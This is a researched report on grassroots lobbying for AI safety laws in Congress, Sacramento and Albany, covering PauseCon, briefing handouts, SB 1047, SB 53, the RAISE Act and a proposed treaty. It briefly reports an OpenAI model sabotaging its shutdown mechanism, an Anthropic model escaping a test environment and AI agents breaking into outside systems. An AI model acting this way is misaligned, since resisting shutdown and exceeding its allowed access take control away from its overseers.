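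It was the MIRI employee's first protest. He liked some of the speeches, disagreed with parts of others, and thought the event was well run. He didn't see it attract much attention, though a few passers-by stopped to talk, and he suspects that people in Washington see too many protests to care. There seems to have been little or no press coverage. He believes the rally mainly benefited the people in it, who came to see themselves as part of a movement. He may well be right, and this would affect whether they lobby again, but it is different from influencing Congress.

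### Alon Torres's briefing papers

The same month, Alon Torres put briefing papers online that anyone could use to visit a congressional office without joining PauseCon. Torres is a technology consultant who spent eight years at Google as a site reliability engineer, keeping large services running. In *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, Torres (2026) says that he prepared the papers for meetings with congressional offices in Washington. He doesn't say how many meetings he had or whether he was at PauseCon.

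His handout, *AI Safety Briefing*, is four pages long. The latest news story in it is from 8 April 2026, so he finished this version only days before PauseCon or later that month. The four pages cover the following:

- The people who are worried. Torres lists signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction from AI should be a global priority, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and adds polls showing that Americans want safety rules.
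- How fast AI is improving. He uses estimates from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how long a task takes a human if an AI can complete it half the time. The figure rose from about four minutes in 2023 to 12 hours in 2026.
- AI systems behaving in ways their makers didn't want. In one experiment, an OpenAI model sabotaged the mechanism for shutting it down in 79 out of 100 tests.
- What the office can do, including supporting a treaty against superintelligence and getting national security agencies to act.

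*Meeting Cheat Sheet* is meant only for the visitor to read. Torres allots two minutes to thanks and introductions, five to who is worried, seven to the main ideas, eight to solutions, and the last eight to questions and the ask. A visitor who followed this would spend 22 minutes presenting before the staffer's turn. De Simone's plan sets aside ten minutes just for asking the staffer questions. Torres warns visitors not to dominate the conversation, but his timetable makes this advice hard to follow.

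The two men also disagree about whether to tailor the message. De Simone has volunteers adapt it to the member, while Torres tells them to keep it the same for every audience. Torres also advises against leading with doom, whereas PauseAI US leads with a treaty to prevent extinction. Tailoring seems better for a first meeting, since a staffer who covers four other subjects needs a reason to remember this one. Torres's rule has the advantage that two offices comparing notes will have heard the same thing.

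Some of the material has problems that a careful staffer could find in a few minutes, which could embarrass a volunteer. Torres suggests answering the objection that experts disagree by saying that they disagree only about whether the risk is 10 or 50 per cent and how soon it will arrive. But many AI researchers put the risk far below 10 per cent, and some dismiss it altogether. He also says, without giving a source, that the creators of AI understand about 3 per cent of it. His own advice to admit ignorance would serve a volunteer better than that figure. According to the handout's first page, Anthropic's newest AI escaped from a secure test environment, but the third page attributes the escape to an earlier version.

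His advice drawn from more than 140 briefings is based on someone else's experience. He credits the lessons to Leticia, of ControlAI, and cites an article about briefing "140+ Lawmakers" as their source. He calls these congressional briefings, but ControlAI, which began in London, claims only "100+" briefings in Congress, so some or most of the 140 may have been with British politicians. Some lessons, such as accepting a cup of coffee, apply in both countries, but what worked on a member of Parliament may not work on a legislative assistant, who can't take a public position.

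Torres tells visitors to ask first for two briefings, one from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and one from ControlAI, for which he gives an employee's email address. A volunteer who followed the whole sheet would therefore be introducing the office to a professional lobbying group. That could be an efficient use of a constituent's access, but if ControlAI then briefed the office, the same contact could be counted twice, once as a volunteer meeting and once in ControlAI's own total.

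### From May to early October 2026

At the time of PauseCon, PauseAI US had about 30 local groups and wanted about 75 by the end of the year, according to the MIRI employee. One participant was thinking of driving around the country to start new ones. The group's reported total of more than 50 is probably a later count. More groups should mean more people asking for meetings near home, but those people might not go to Washington, or publish anything if they did.

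The July attack on Hugging Face gave volunteers a much better reason to meet with their legislators. Blair, the Pittsburgh oboist, used it to get a second meeting, but no group seems to have brought volunteers to Washington in response. A trip would have been hard to organize quickly, because Congress normally leaves for recess in August and PauseAI US had needed almost two months between its first deadline and its meetings.

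Torchbearer Community gives no dates for any visits to Congress in these months, and ControlAI was working there through its paid staff.

Some people protested instead of lobbying their representatives. On 10 August, students demonstrated outside OpenAI's new lobbying office, a few blocks from the White House (Common Dreams, 2026). One complained that their generation had no guarantee of jobs after college or of clean drinking water, which were different fears from those of the PauseCon volunteers.

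The largest gathering of the autumn was the Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September, a day-long conference in Washington organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. Legislators, economists and technology experts filled the auditorium, according to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, called for a ban on AI systems too powerful for humans to control. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, talked about jobs and the dignity of work. He also described what constituents had been telling him about data centres, including their water use and noise, and about the future of their children, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon*. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also spoke.

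PauseCon's volunteers had hoped for a few minutes with one member of Congress, while the institute got several to speak on a stage. But the assembly was not a lobby day, because the members addressed an audience instead of meeting constituents in their offices. People who attended may have visited their representatives that week, but neither The National nor CBS News mentions it. Another group, Humans First, has also advertised a public event with legislators, *The People’s AI Townhall*, which invites citizens to question members of Congress about AI, particularly its effects on children. At one point, its sign-up page showed three people going.

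After the assembly, volunteers had little time left to meet House members in Washington. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that the House was due to go into recess from the end of that week until early November, though a group of Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to keep it in session until it had passed AI safeguards. Staffers can still take meetings in Washington during a recess, but in the weeks before the midterm elections, members would be easiest to find in their home districts.

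## What did volunteers do in Sacramento and Albany?

In late August 2025, 20 high school and college students went to Sacramento with Encode to ask for AI legislation. This is the closest thing on record to a volunteer lobby day on AI safety in either state capital. Nobody seems to have published an account of one in Albany. Most volunteers who tried to influence the state bills called or wrote. The sponsors of California's SB 1047 counted more than 4,000 calls to Governor Gavin Newsom's office in September 2024, and more than 150 parents signed a letter to Governor Kathy Hochul of New York in December 2025.

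Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after getting the legislature to agree to changes. In all three cases the legislature passed the bill fairly comfortably and the governor was harder to persuade.

### Before SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account of the first bill on the blog Astral Codex Ten, opens with the blogger's former girlfriend visiting a state senator's office because someone had asked her to explain AI risk to him. The blogger says that she hadn't known states had senators and that she worked out what to say in the car. A few months later, she heard that the senator had taken her words to heart and was thinking about how to help. The blogger doesn't say when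 the visit happened or whether she went on her own behalf, so it may not count as a volunteer visit.

Wiener also sought out people who were worried about AI. In 2023 he attended a series of "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the future of the technology. He later told a committee that he and his staff had held hundreds of conversations about AI policy from early 2023 onwards. He published a detailed outline of the bill, SB 1047, in September 2023 and introduced it the following February. Volunteers probably had their best chance to shape it in the months before there was a text for Wiener to defend or industry lobbyists to attack, and living in San Francisco would have helped.

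### Two minutes at the microphone

By the summer of 2024, SB 1047 applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train. Before training such a model and before releasing it, a developer would have to assess whether it could cause a catastrophe and take steps to reduce the risk. Wiener's examples were a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or more than $500 million of harm. The developer would have to be able to shut down any model still in its possession, and cloud companies would have to know who was buying enough computing power to train one. The bill would not require licences. Before a hearing that April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explained that the bill would also create a state body to oversee developers and a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

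California's legislature lets volunteers speak at hearings on bills, which Congress mostly doesn't. Its committees hold a public hearing on a bill before they vote, and anyone who attends can go to the microphone without an appointment. Each side's two main witnesses get about two minutes each, but everyone else may give only a name, an organisation and a position. Thomas Umberg, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, calls these short statements "me too" testimony in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation.

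The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill on 18 June 2024. Sneha Revanur, Encode's 19-year-old founder, was one of the two main witnesses in favour. She told the committee that a handful of companies were shaping a future that her generation would inherit, and that California had to act because Congress had stalled. The other main witness was Ari Kagan, who spoke for Economic Security California Action, another of the bill's sponsors, and mentioned that he had founded an AI startup. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), four more people also registered their support, all on behalf of organisations, including the union SEIU.

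Two weeks later Encode sent Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, to the judiciary committee, alongside Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Gandhi complained that people had threatened members of the group and attacked its credibility over the bill. Six others registered support, again all for organisations or companies, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024).

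No private citizen spoke in favour of SB 1047 at either hearing. Chris Nicholson, a machine learning engineer, was the only person who went to the microphone without naming an organisation or company, and he strongly opposed the bill.

The other opponents mostly represented business groups. After the main witnesses had finished, ten people registered opposition and four registered support in June, compared with 11 and six in July. Some of the opponents would have accepted the bill with changes. A dozen volunteers could have reversed the balance at either hearing. It might not have mattered much, since both committees passed the bill anyway, but few forms of lobbying take so little effort. Jacqui Irwin, an Assembly member on the privacy committee, said that AI legislation was all they had been hearing about for six months, so she probably didn't need volunteers to tell her that the subject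 was important.

### Three days in August 2024

SB 1047 next went to the Assembly's appropriations committee, which considers what bills would cost the state. On 7 August the committee put it on the suspense file, a list of bills that it would decide on together at a hearing on 15 August. On 12 August, Holly Elmore and Felix De Simone of PauseAI US posted an appeal for help. De Simone's rule was that a volunteer needs four to six weeks to get a meeting with a legislator's office, so by then only calls and emails were practical.

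In *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047!*, Elmore and De Simone (2024) asked readers to email the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, and its vice-chair, Kate Sanchez, urging them to advance the bill without weakening it. They also asked readers to phone both offices, preferably on the Tuesday or Wednesday. They said each call could take about a minute and everything together would take no more than five.

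They addressed the appeal to all Californians, although Wicks and Sanchez each represent one of 80 Assembly districts. Most people who answered it would have been calling offices outside their own districts. Volunteers are usually advised to call their own representatives, but a committee chair has power over bills that affect the whole state, so her staff have some reason to listen to people who can't vote for her.

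Elmore and De Simone also made a mistake at first, writing that misinformation and lobbying by big technology companies had stalled the bill in committee. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, pointed out that any bill costing the state more than $150,000 routinely goes onto the suspense file. The two then changed the sentence to say, correctly, that the bill risked failing or getting weaker. The original claim could have embarrassed volunteers who repeated it to Wicks's staff, because it misdescribed the procedure of the staff's own committee.

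One reader, who lived in Wicks's area but couldn't vote, described calling her office to ask whether it would accept support from a non-voter. The person who answered noted it down. The caller thought they had explained the bill badly and saw no sign that the staff member understood the point. Another reader wrote to his own Assembly member, citing the support of "Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell". Bengio has won the award, the highest in computer science, but Russell has not.

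One commenter believed that offices did little more than count how many people were for and against a bill. If they only count, neither the hesitation nor the error did any harm. The commenter thought that 300 people asking Wicks to keep a particular clause might achieve more than 300 general messages of support, and regretted that people worried about AI catastrophe had never agreed on which clauses mattered most. Elmore and De Simone's request to avoid watering the bill down didn't solve this, because an office could agree with it and still cut whatever it liked.

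The committee passed SB 1047 by 11 votes to 3 on 15 August, with amendments that changed it a good deal:

- Developers who lied to the state would face civil penalties instead of criminal charges for perjury.
- The new regulator disappeared, and an existing state agency took over some of its work.
- Developers would have to take "reasonable care" against catastrophe, a looser standard than the "reasonable assurance" in the earlier text.
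- The attorney general could seek civil penalties only after a harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.
- Developers who adapted someone else's model for less than $10 million would have no duties under the bill.

People who called in response to the appeal got the vote they asked for, but the bill's text had changed. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that Wiener made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom. Nobody seems to have published the number of calls to Wicks and Sanchez.

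The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. *Our Side of the Story* gives totals that differ by about one vote on each side.

### One month to reach Newsom

Newsom, whose constituents included every Californian, had until 30 September to decide. A California governor can sign or veto a bill but can't send it back with changes to the wording, so supporters could now only ask him to sign it.

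The SB 1047 coalition's website told supporters how to contact Newsom. They could post a prewritten message to him on Twitter, or call his office, press 1 and then 6, and say their name, their town and that they wanted him to sign the bill. On 9 September a plane towed a banner with the same request around the state capitol from 4 to 7 p.m. The flight did not require volunteers. Economic Security Project's *SB 1047 Takes Flight!* (2024) announced it, explaining that AI safety was "too important to go unnoticed".

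The sponsors later said that over 4,000 supporters had called Newsom's office that month and over 7,000 had signed a petition from Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. They said the bill's supporters also included more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, over 100 youth leaders and at least 180 artists. If the figure for calls is right, about one Californian in 10,000 phoned, eight times the 500 or so calls that PauseAI US reports from one of its campaigns against federal preemption. But the sponsors were trying to show that the bill was popular, and they don't explain how they counted the calls. They may have counted people who clicked a link or reported a call on a form.

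The opposition had ways to reach Newsom besides his office's public phone line. *Our Side of the Story* points to Ron Conway, an investor and donor who had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and who apparently lobbied against the bill. The blogger's sources are anonymous and were on the losing side, so his explanation of Newsom's motives deserves some caution.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. The same day, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

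### SB 53 and the 20 students

When Newsom vetoed the earlier bill, he announced a group of experts to advise on frontier AI, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations. SB 53 was narrower at the start of 2025. On 9 July, Wiener added a requirement for the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and report serious incidents. Encode AI (2025) welcomed the change. It sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, which also campaigns for AI safety laws.

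By September, SB 53 covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold that only a few companies would reach. Those with annual revenue above $500 million would have to make detailed safety disclosures, review their safety plans each year, and send the state's emergency services office confidential assessments of the risks from models they used only internally. Smaller companies training such models would have to disclose basic safety information. The bill protected employees who reported dangers, and a company could be liable for $1 million per violation. Wiener kept the public computing cluster but dropped the shutdown requirement. Unlike SB 1047, which would have required companies to take care to prevent a catastrophe, SB 53 mainly required them to disclose what they were doing to prevent one.

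The Assembly changed the bill so much on the floor that it had to go back to the privacy committee on 11 September, in the last days of the session. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, testified there that he had been in Sacramento "a couple weeks ago" with 20 high school and college students, who had come to tell legislators how urgently they felt the state should act on AI. He said the students believed in the technology but saw it heading the same way as unregulated social media. The transcript is in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

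Billen described the visit as "what we told you all", so the students evidently spoke to some legislators, possibly including members of that committee. He didn't list the offices they visited or say whether they asked for SB 53 by name. He also didn't say whether the students made the case themselves, which would make this a volunteer lobby day, or whether he did most of the talking, which would make it a staff briefing that they attended.

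The number of students is also a poor guide to how many offices they visited. Twenty students working in pairs, with six meetings per pair, could have visited half of California's 120 legislators in a day, but as a single group they would have visited only six.

Volunteers again left the speaking at the hearing to professionals. Three people registered support after the main witnesses, one of them on behalf of Anthropic, a frontier AI company that once had doubts about SB 1047. Four representatives of business and technology associations opposed the bill, more politely than the year before. The California Chamber of Commerce, whose representative had told the same committee in 2024 that it was strongly opposed, now wanted amendments and thanked Wiener for his work.

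Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice-chair, asked Wiener what worst case he had in mind and whether it could destroy the human race. He cited weapons of mass destruction and attacks on banks and the electric grid. He did not say that AI might cause human extinction, though many of the volunteers took up lobbying because they fear it. The committee passed the bill 12 to 1.

Billen told the committee that the last amendments came from negotiations with Newsom's administration and interested groups. Wiener had settled the terms with the governor's staff before the legislature's final vote, which left callers less to do in September. Newsom signed SB 53 on the 29th, a year to the day after the veto.

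Volunteers could also take part in California's debates by signing letters, but a bill's sponsors usually organised these letters. AI scholars wrote in support of Senator Jerry McNerney's separate bill for voluntary AI testing, and Fathom, the nonprofit that published their letter, was a sponsor of the bill. *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*, from McNerney's office, presented it as evidence that a more modest proposal could win over opponents of the earlier, broader one. It is unclear whether volunteers went to Sacramento over the frontier AI bills of 2026.

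### The RAISE Act before it reached Hochul

The public event closest to a lobby day in Albany was a press conference in the Capitol on 20 May 2025, where Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the state Senate's technology committee, presented a package of AI bills as part of her annual AI Week. She called for the bills to pass before the session ended (Gonzalez 2025, *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Legislators Announce Transformative AI Legislative Package*). Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* reports that lawmakers and supporters joined her, but doesn't give the number of supporters.

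The RAISE Act, by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, was only one item in the package. The others covered subjects such as discrimination by algorithms, chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, and software that landlords use to make decisions. Pluribus News lists unions, privacy advocates and groups concerned with young people's safety online as backers of the push. Some attendees may have been volunteers worried about AI catastrophe, but it would be an exaggeration to call it their event.

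The legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June, the last scheduled day of the session, along with hundreds of other bills. WRVO (2025), a public radio station in central New York, quoted Bores as saying that AI policy should often be made at the federal level but that Washington was moving slowly.

As passed, the act covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier models. They would have to write a safety plan before releasing a model and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. They could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as the death or injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Willkie (2025), compared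 with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open-source AI, ran a campaign page warning that the act would drive researchers and businesses out of New York. The group also objected, in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, that nobody can foresee every harm a product might cause. Encode AI answered that developers would only have to report how they tested for a short list of very severe risks. That answer understated the bill, which also banned risky releases.

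### Calls and letters to Hochul

New York governors have more room to bargain than California's. After the two houses pass a bill, they normally hold it until the governor asks for it, which can take months. Once the bill arrives, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act. The governor can also agree to sign on condition that the legislature passes changes, called chapter amendments, in the new year. Estimates of how often Governor Hochul does this range from one bill in seven to one in three.

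As a result, SB 1047's supporters could only ask Newsom to sign the bill, but the RAISE Act's supporters had to ask Hochul both to sign the bill and to keep its text intact. A technology industry association was already urging her to bring the bill closer to SB 53. If callers asked only for her signature, she could have met their request by signing a version that industry had rewritten.

The act reached Governor Hochul on 9 December 2025. One New Yorker who phoned her office that day could leave a message or speak to an agent, and left a message asking her to keep the provisions that went further than SB 53. Supporters could also sign a petition or send her a ready-made letter with more modest requests. No total for the calls seems to be public, so they can't be compared with the 4,000 calls that SB 1047's sponsors claimed.

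The most visible appeal came on 12 December, when a group of parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the act as the legislature had passed it. Some had lost children and blamed chatbots or social media. The parents accused some of the world's largest AI companies of lobbying aggressively against even basic safety requirements. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, published the letter. The Verge, a technology news site, reported more than 150 signatories. The Tech Oversight Project's round-up of that week's coverage included the Verge article and an opinion piece in the Buffalo News on why AI companies should have to follow rules, as students do.

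The parents' losses made them hard for Hochul to ignore, but the RAISE Act would have done little about what had happened to them. It covered disasters that killed or injured at least 100 people or caused enormous damage, and a chatbot that drives one child to suicide falls far below that threshold. Wiener had acknowledged a similar limit in SB 53, telling the privacy committee that such a death might or might not fit the bill's definitions. The parents may have wanted the act as a first step, or because they thought companies that hurt children should be held accountable, so Hochul could not have taken the 150 signatures as evidence that all the signers feared superintelligence.

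Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in December, with changes that the legislature adopted in 2026. The changes cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

People went to Albany in 2026 over other AI issues. Maria Raine, whose teenage son died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, went to the Capitol to argue for rules that protect children, according to the New York State Senate. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, held a lobby day there against data centres. Its state director, Laura Shindell, said that New Yorkers wanted lower utility bills and a healthier environment, and that data centres stood in the way of both.

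## What did the volunteers ask legislators to do?

In Sacramento and Albany, supporters mostly campaigned for existing bills. The main request at PauseCon was not tied to a bill. PauseAI US told its volunteers to begin by asking every office to support a global treaty halting frontier AI development and to speak publicly about the risk of human extinction. As a compromise, volunteers could ask an office to back the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced AI systems.

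### Requests for every office, and extra ones for some committees

Presidents negotiate treaties and the Senate approves them by a two-thirds vote. House members have no formal role, and most of the offices PauseCon's volunteers could have visited were in the House. The Senate had no draft treaty before it, so an office that agreed to support a treaty could have been promising a speech, a letter to the State Department or nothing in particular.

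The request to speak publicly was easier to check, because reporters and rival candidates will notice if a legislator says that AI might cause human extinction. The MIRI employee who described PauseCon asked the offices he met with to join what he called a growing bipartisan list of colleagues who had already acknowledged the risk. Speaking publicly is also a sensible step towards a treaty, since a member who has never mentioned extinction is unlikely to call for an international halt.

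PauseAI US formally endorsed the AI Risk Evaluation Act, spending some of its limited lobbying budget to do so. The Act was a Senate bill, so only senators could cosponsor it. The MIRI employee raised it when he met alone with Representative Donald Norcross's staff. Norcross could have praised the Act, but he would have needed a matching House bill to cosponsor.

Volunteers had extra requests for members of certain committees. They were to ask members of the foreign affairs committees of both houses, and of the House committee on China, for a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty. They were to ask members of the commerce committees for a hearing on extinction risk and domestic regulation. They were also to ask senators on the commerce committee to push for a floor vote on the Act, although the committee had not yet approved the bill and would normally have to do so first.

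Committee chairs decide whether to hold hearings, and in April 2026 all of them were Republicans. The New Jersey volunteers had two senators on relevant committees, Andy Kim on commerce and Cory Booker on foreign relations, but both are Democrats. The MIRI employee thought his members of Congress had little influence and focused on the treaty and extinction.

Supporters at home could choose between the two policies. PauseAI Phoenix's *Grassroots action workshop* offered one online tool for the treaty and another for the Act. An office could therefore hear on the same evening from one caller who wanted a worldwide halt and another who wanted the Department of Energy to run tests.

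### What the AI Risk Evaluation Act would require

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as in SB 53. The energy secretary would have 90 days after the bill became law to set up a testing programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

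Developers of these systems would have to take part in the programme and give the secretary any material needed to run it. The secretary could ask for a system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns during training). A developer who refused could not release the system. The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

The tests would look for signs that a system might escape human control, deceive the people running it, help a foreign adversary build weapons, or endanger critical infrastructure. They would also cover serious damage to civil liberties, competition, and the labour market. Some of the definitions are very broad. For example, loss of control includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which most chatbot users have seen happen.

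Within 360 days, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, with recommendations on licensing, certification and ways to monitor AI hardware. The programme would also have to prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Senator Hawley's office (2025) gave the programme a more ordinary purpose in its press release *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, saying it would track concerns about national security, civil liberties and labour protections.

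Under the bill, a developer that cooperated fully and got an alarming report could release the system the next day, because there is no pass mark and the department has no power to stop it. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie said in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that developers would have to submit their systems for testing before release. This is a fair summary, but a volunteer could easily take it to mean that a system has to pass.

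The Act resembles the sample request in PauseAI's lobbying guide but isn't the same. In the sample, outside testers check every system above a certain level of capability for malicious uses. Under the Act, the government would do the testing, bring in outside assessors "to the extent feasible" and choose which systems to cover based on computing power. The sample also doesn't mention superintelligence, the part of the Act that PauseAI's supporters care about most. A volunteer who put the Act's name into the sample script would therefore misdescribe the bill.

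### A serious bill or a statement of position?

Some people at PauseCon called the Act a messaging bill, one its sponsors introduce to stake out a position and don't expect to pass. Others called it solid regulation that would make companies more transparent. The MIRI employee had mixed feelings but thought it worth supporting either way.

Plenty of evidence suggests that Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is a messaging bill. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security legislation, points out in its *Review* (2025) that the bill provides no new money, although the department would have to test some of the most complex software in the world. Neither sponsor sits on the commerce committee, which has to approve the bill. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that the White House was already warning that AI regulation could slow innovation and help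 China. A Republican Senate also seems unlikely to pass a bill that lists nationalising AI companies as an option.

*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by a member of MIRI's technical governance team, evaluates the Act as working legislation and supports most of it. It argues that officials would learn how the most advanced systems work before the public got them, and that the required plan would force Congress to return to the subject. It criticizes the bill for containing nothing on superintelligence built in other countries, and for not requiring companies to disclose anything before they train a system or use it internally.

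The second gap may be smaller than the author thought. The bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer, and developers must answer the secretary's requests even if they release nothing. But it defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" above the threshold, so a company's lawyers could argue that the duty to answer begins only when training has finished.

The blog's author, who is wary of the bill, also took it seriously. He argued that the duty to hand over information, backed by large fines, would be regulation in practice and would certainly grow into something more active. So a supporter and a sceptic both thought the Act would matter if it became law. The people who called it a messaging bill were probably judging its chances of passing, which were poor, so their view is compatible with this one. A senator's name on the Act is all a volunteer needs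 if it is a message, but if it is policy, a volunteer should also ask for a section on other countries, which PauseAI US doesn't seem to have suggested.

### Where the bill stood in early October 2026

The Senate sent the bill to the commerce committee the day Hawley introduced it, and LegisLetter's legislation-tracking page *S. 2938* lists no later action. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her influence as a subcommittee chair might be enough to get the bill considered, though opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

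The summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside systems, gave the sponsors a new argument. In mid-September they wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote, arguing that industry-led evaluations were not enough. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported both the letter and Speaker Mike Johnson's signal that the House would not act on AI before its recess. President Trump had just called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. By the end of the month, Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce one before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

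Meanwhile, at a hearing on 30 September, Hawley promoted another bill, not yet introduced, that would make companies liable for harm that their AI agents cause. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he also said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. That threat had brought the volunteers to Washington, and PauseAI US's moderate request depended on Hawley.

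### The argument for a treaty

PauseAI US gave volunteers four points to make about the treaty: that China doesn't want to lose control of AI either, that the Cold War showed enemies can cooperate, that inspectors could check compliance by tracking AI chips, and that the public supports a ban. Torres's printed papers contain much the same case in more detail, and MIRI researchers have worked out how such a treaty might operate.

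#### China's interest

Volunteers could say that the Chinese government had publicly expressed concern about losing control of AI. Torres's handout, *AI Safety Briefing*, gives an example from 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. But that promise required almost no sacrifice from China, whereas a halt would mean giving up a technology it is spending heavily to develop. Fortune (2026) also noted in July the long-held belief that pausing would give China the advantage.

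In Astral Codex Ten's imaginary conversation *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a pause readily admits that China might refuse to sign an agreement, or sign and cheat. The supporter is exasperated at having to deny repeatedly that anyone wants America to stop alone, since almost nobody does. PauseAI accepts that countries won't give up a competitive advantage for long if others don't, and says a pause therefore has to be global.

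Torres's *Meeting Cheat Sheet* responds to the concern that China would cheat on an agreement by arguing that everyone loses if any country builds a superintelligence it can't control. This gives China a reason to keep its word only if Chinese leaders believe it, and they may think their own engineers could control one. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, saw an opening in September 2026 for American and Chinese officials to discuss loss of control, but warned against expecting a treaty from that month's meeting.

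#### The Cold War precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear agreements while they had missiles aimed at each other. Torres cites the START treaties, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, as well as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

His list includes a well-known failure, the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly running an enormous weapons programme. The convention still has no inspectors. The Montreal Protocol worked partly because manufacturers could switch to substitutes, and superintelligence has no obvious substitute. A reader of Astral Codex Ten commented that trading examples of cooperation and betrayal would persuade nobody who leaned the other way, and that people should ask which conditions lead rivals to cooperate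 and whether those conditions exist now. The best reply for a volunteer is that the nuclear treaties worked when each side could check on the other, so the strength of the precedent depends on the plan for verification.

#### Following the chips

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Torres compares them to uranium. He proposes an international body that could approve training runs and inspect data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research but let people keep using today's safe applications. Verification is a key part of their plan because the parties don't trust each other. MIRI's leaders also made it a key part of *A Tentative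 Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on their book's website. In the preamble, they recognise that the treaty's stability depends on verifying that everyone complies.

The comparison with uranium is weak in one respect, because weapons-grade uranium has few uses besides weapons, while the chips that could train a dangerous system also run customer service chatbots and weather models. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work. Researchers also keep finding ways to train models with fewer chips, which is a good reason to restrict research as well, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can police research. The American government has also been loosening its control of the chip supply. In December 2025 the Trump administration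 agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are powerful enough to train large models, to approved customers in China.

Volunteers can answer that inspectors would only have to catch projects big enough to be dangerous, which need large buildings and a lot of electricity. This is a decent argument for now, but it weakens as training gets cheaper.

A looser treaty might be easier for China to sign. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes letting development continue above a computing threshold under strict audits, with an international network of AI safety institutes that could order a pause if the risks became unacceptable. Inspectors would have a harder job, however, because they would have to judge how dangerous each model was as well as how large.

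#### The polls

Torres's handout cites a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, in which 64 per cent of Americans said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe. PauseAI's website reports support for a pause of between 64 and 69 per cent. Torres also cites a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, in which 97 per cent wanted safety rules for AI and 80 per cent wanted them even if they slowed development.

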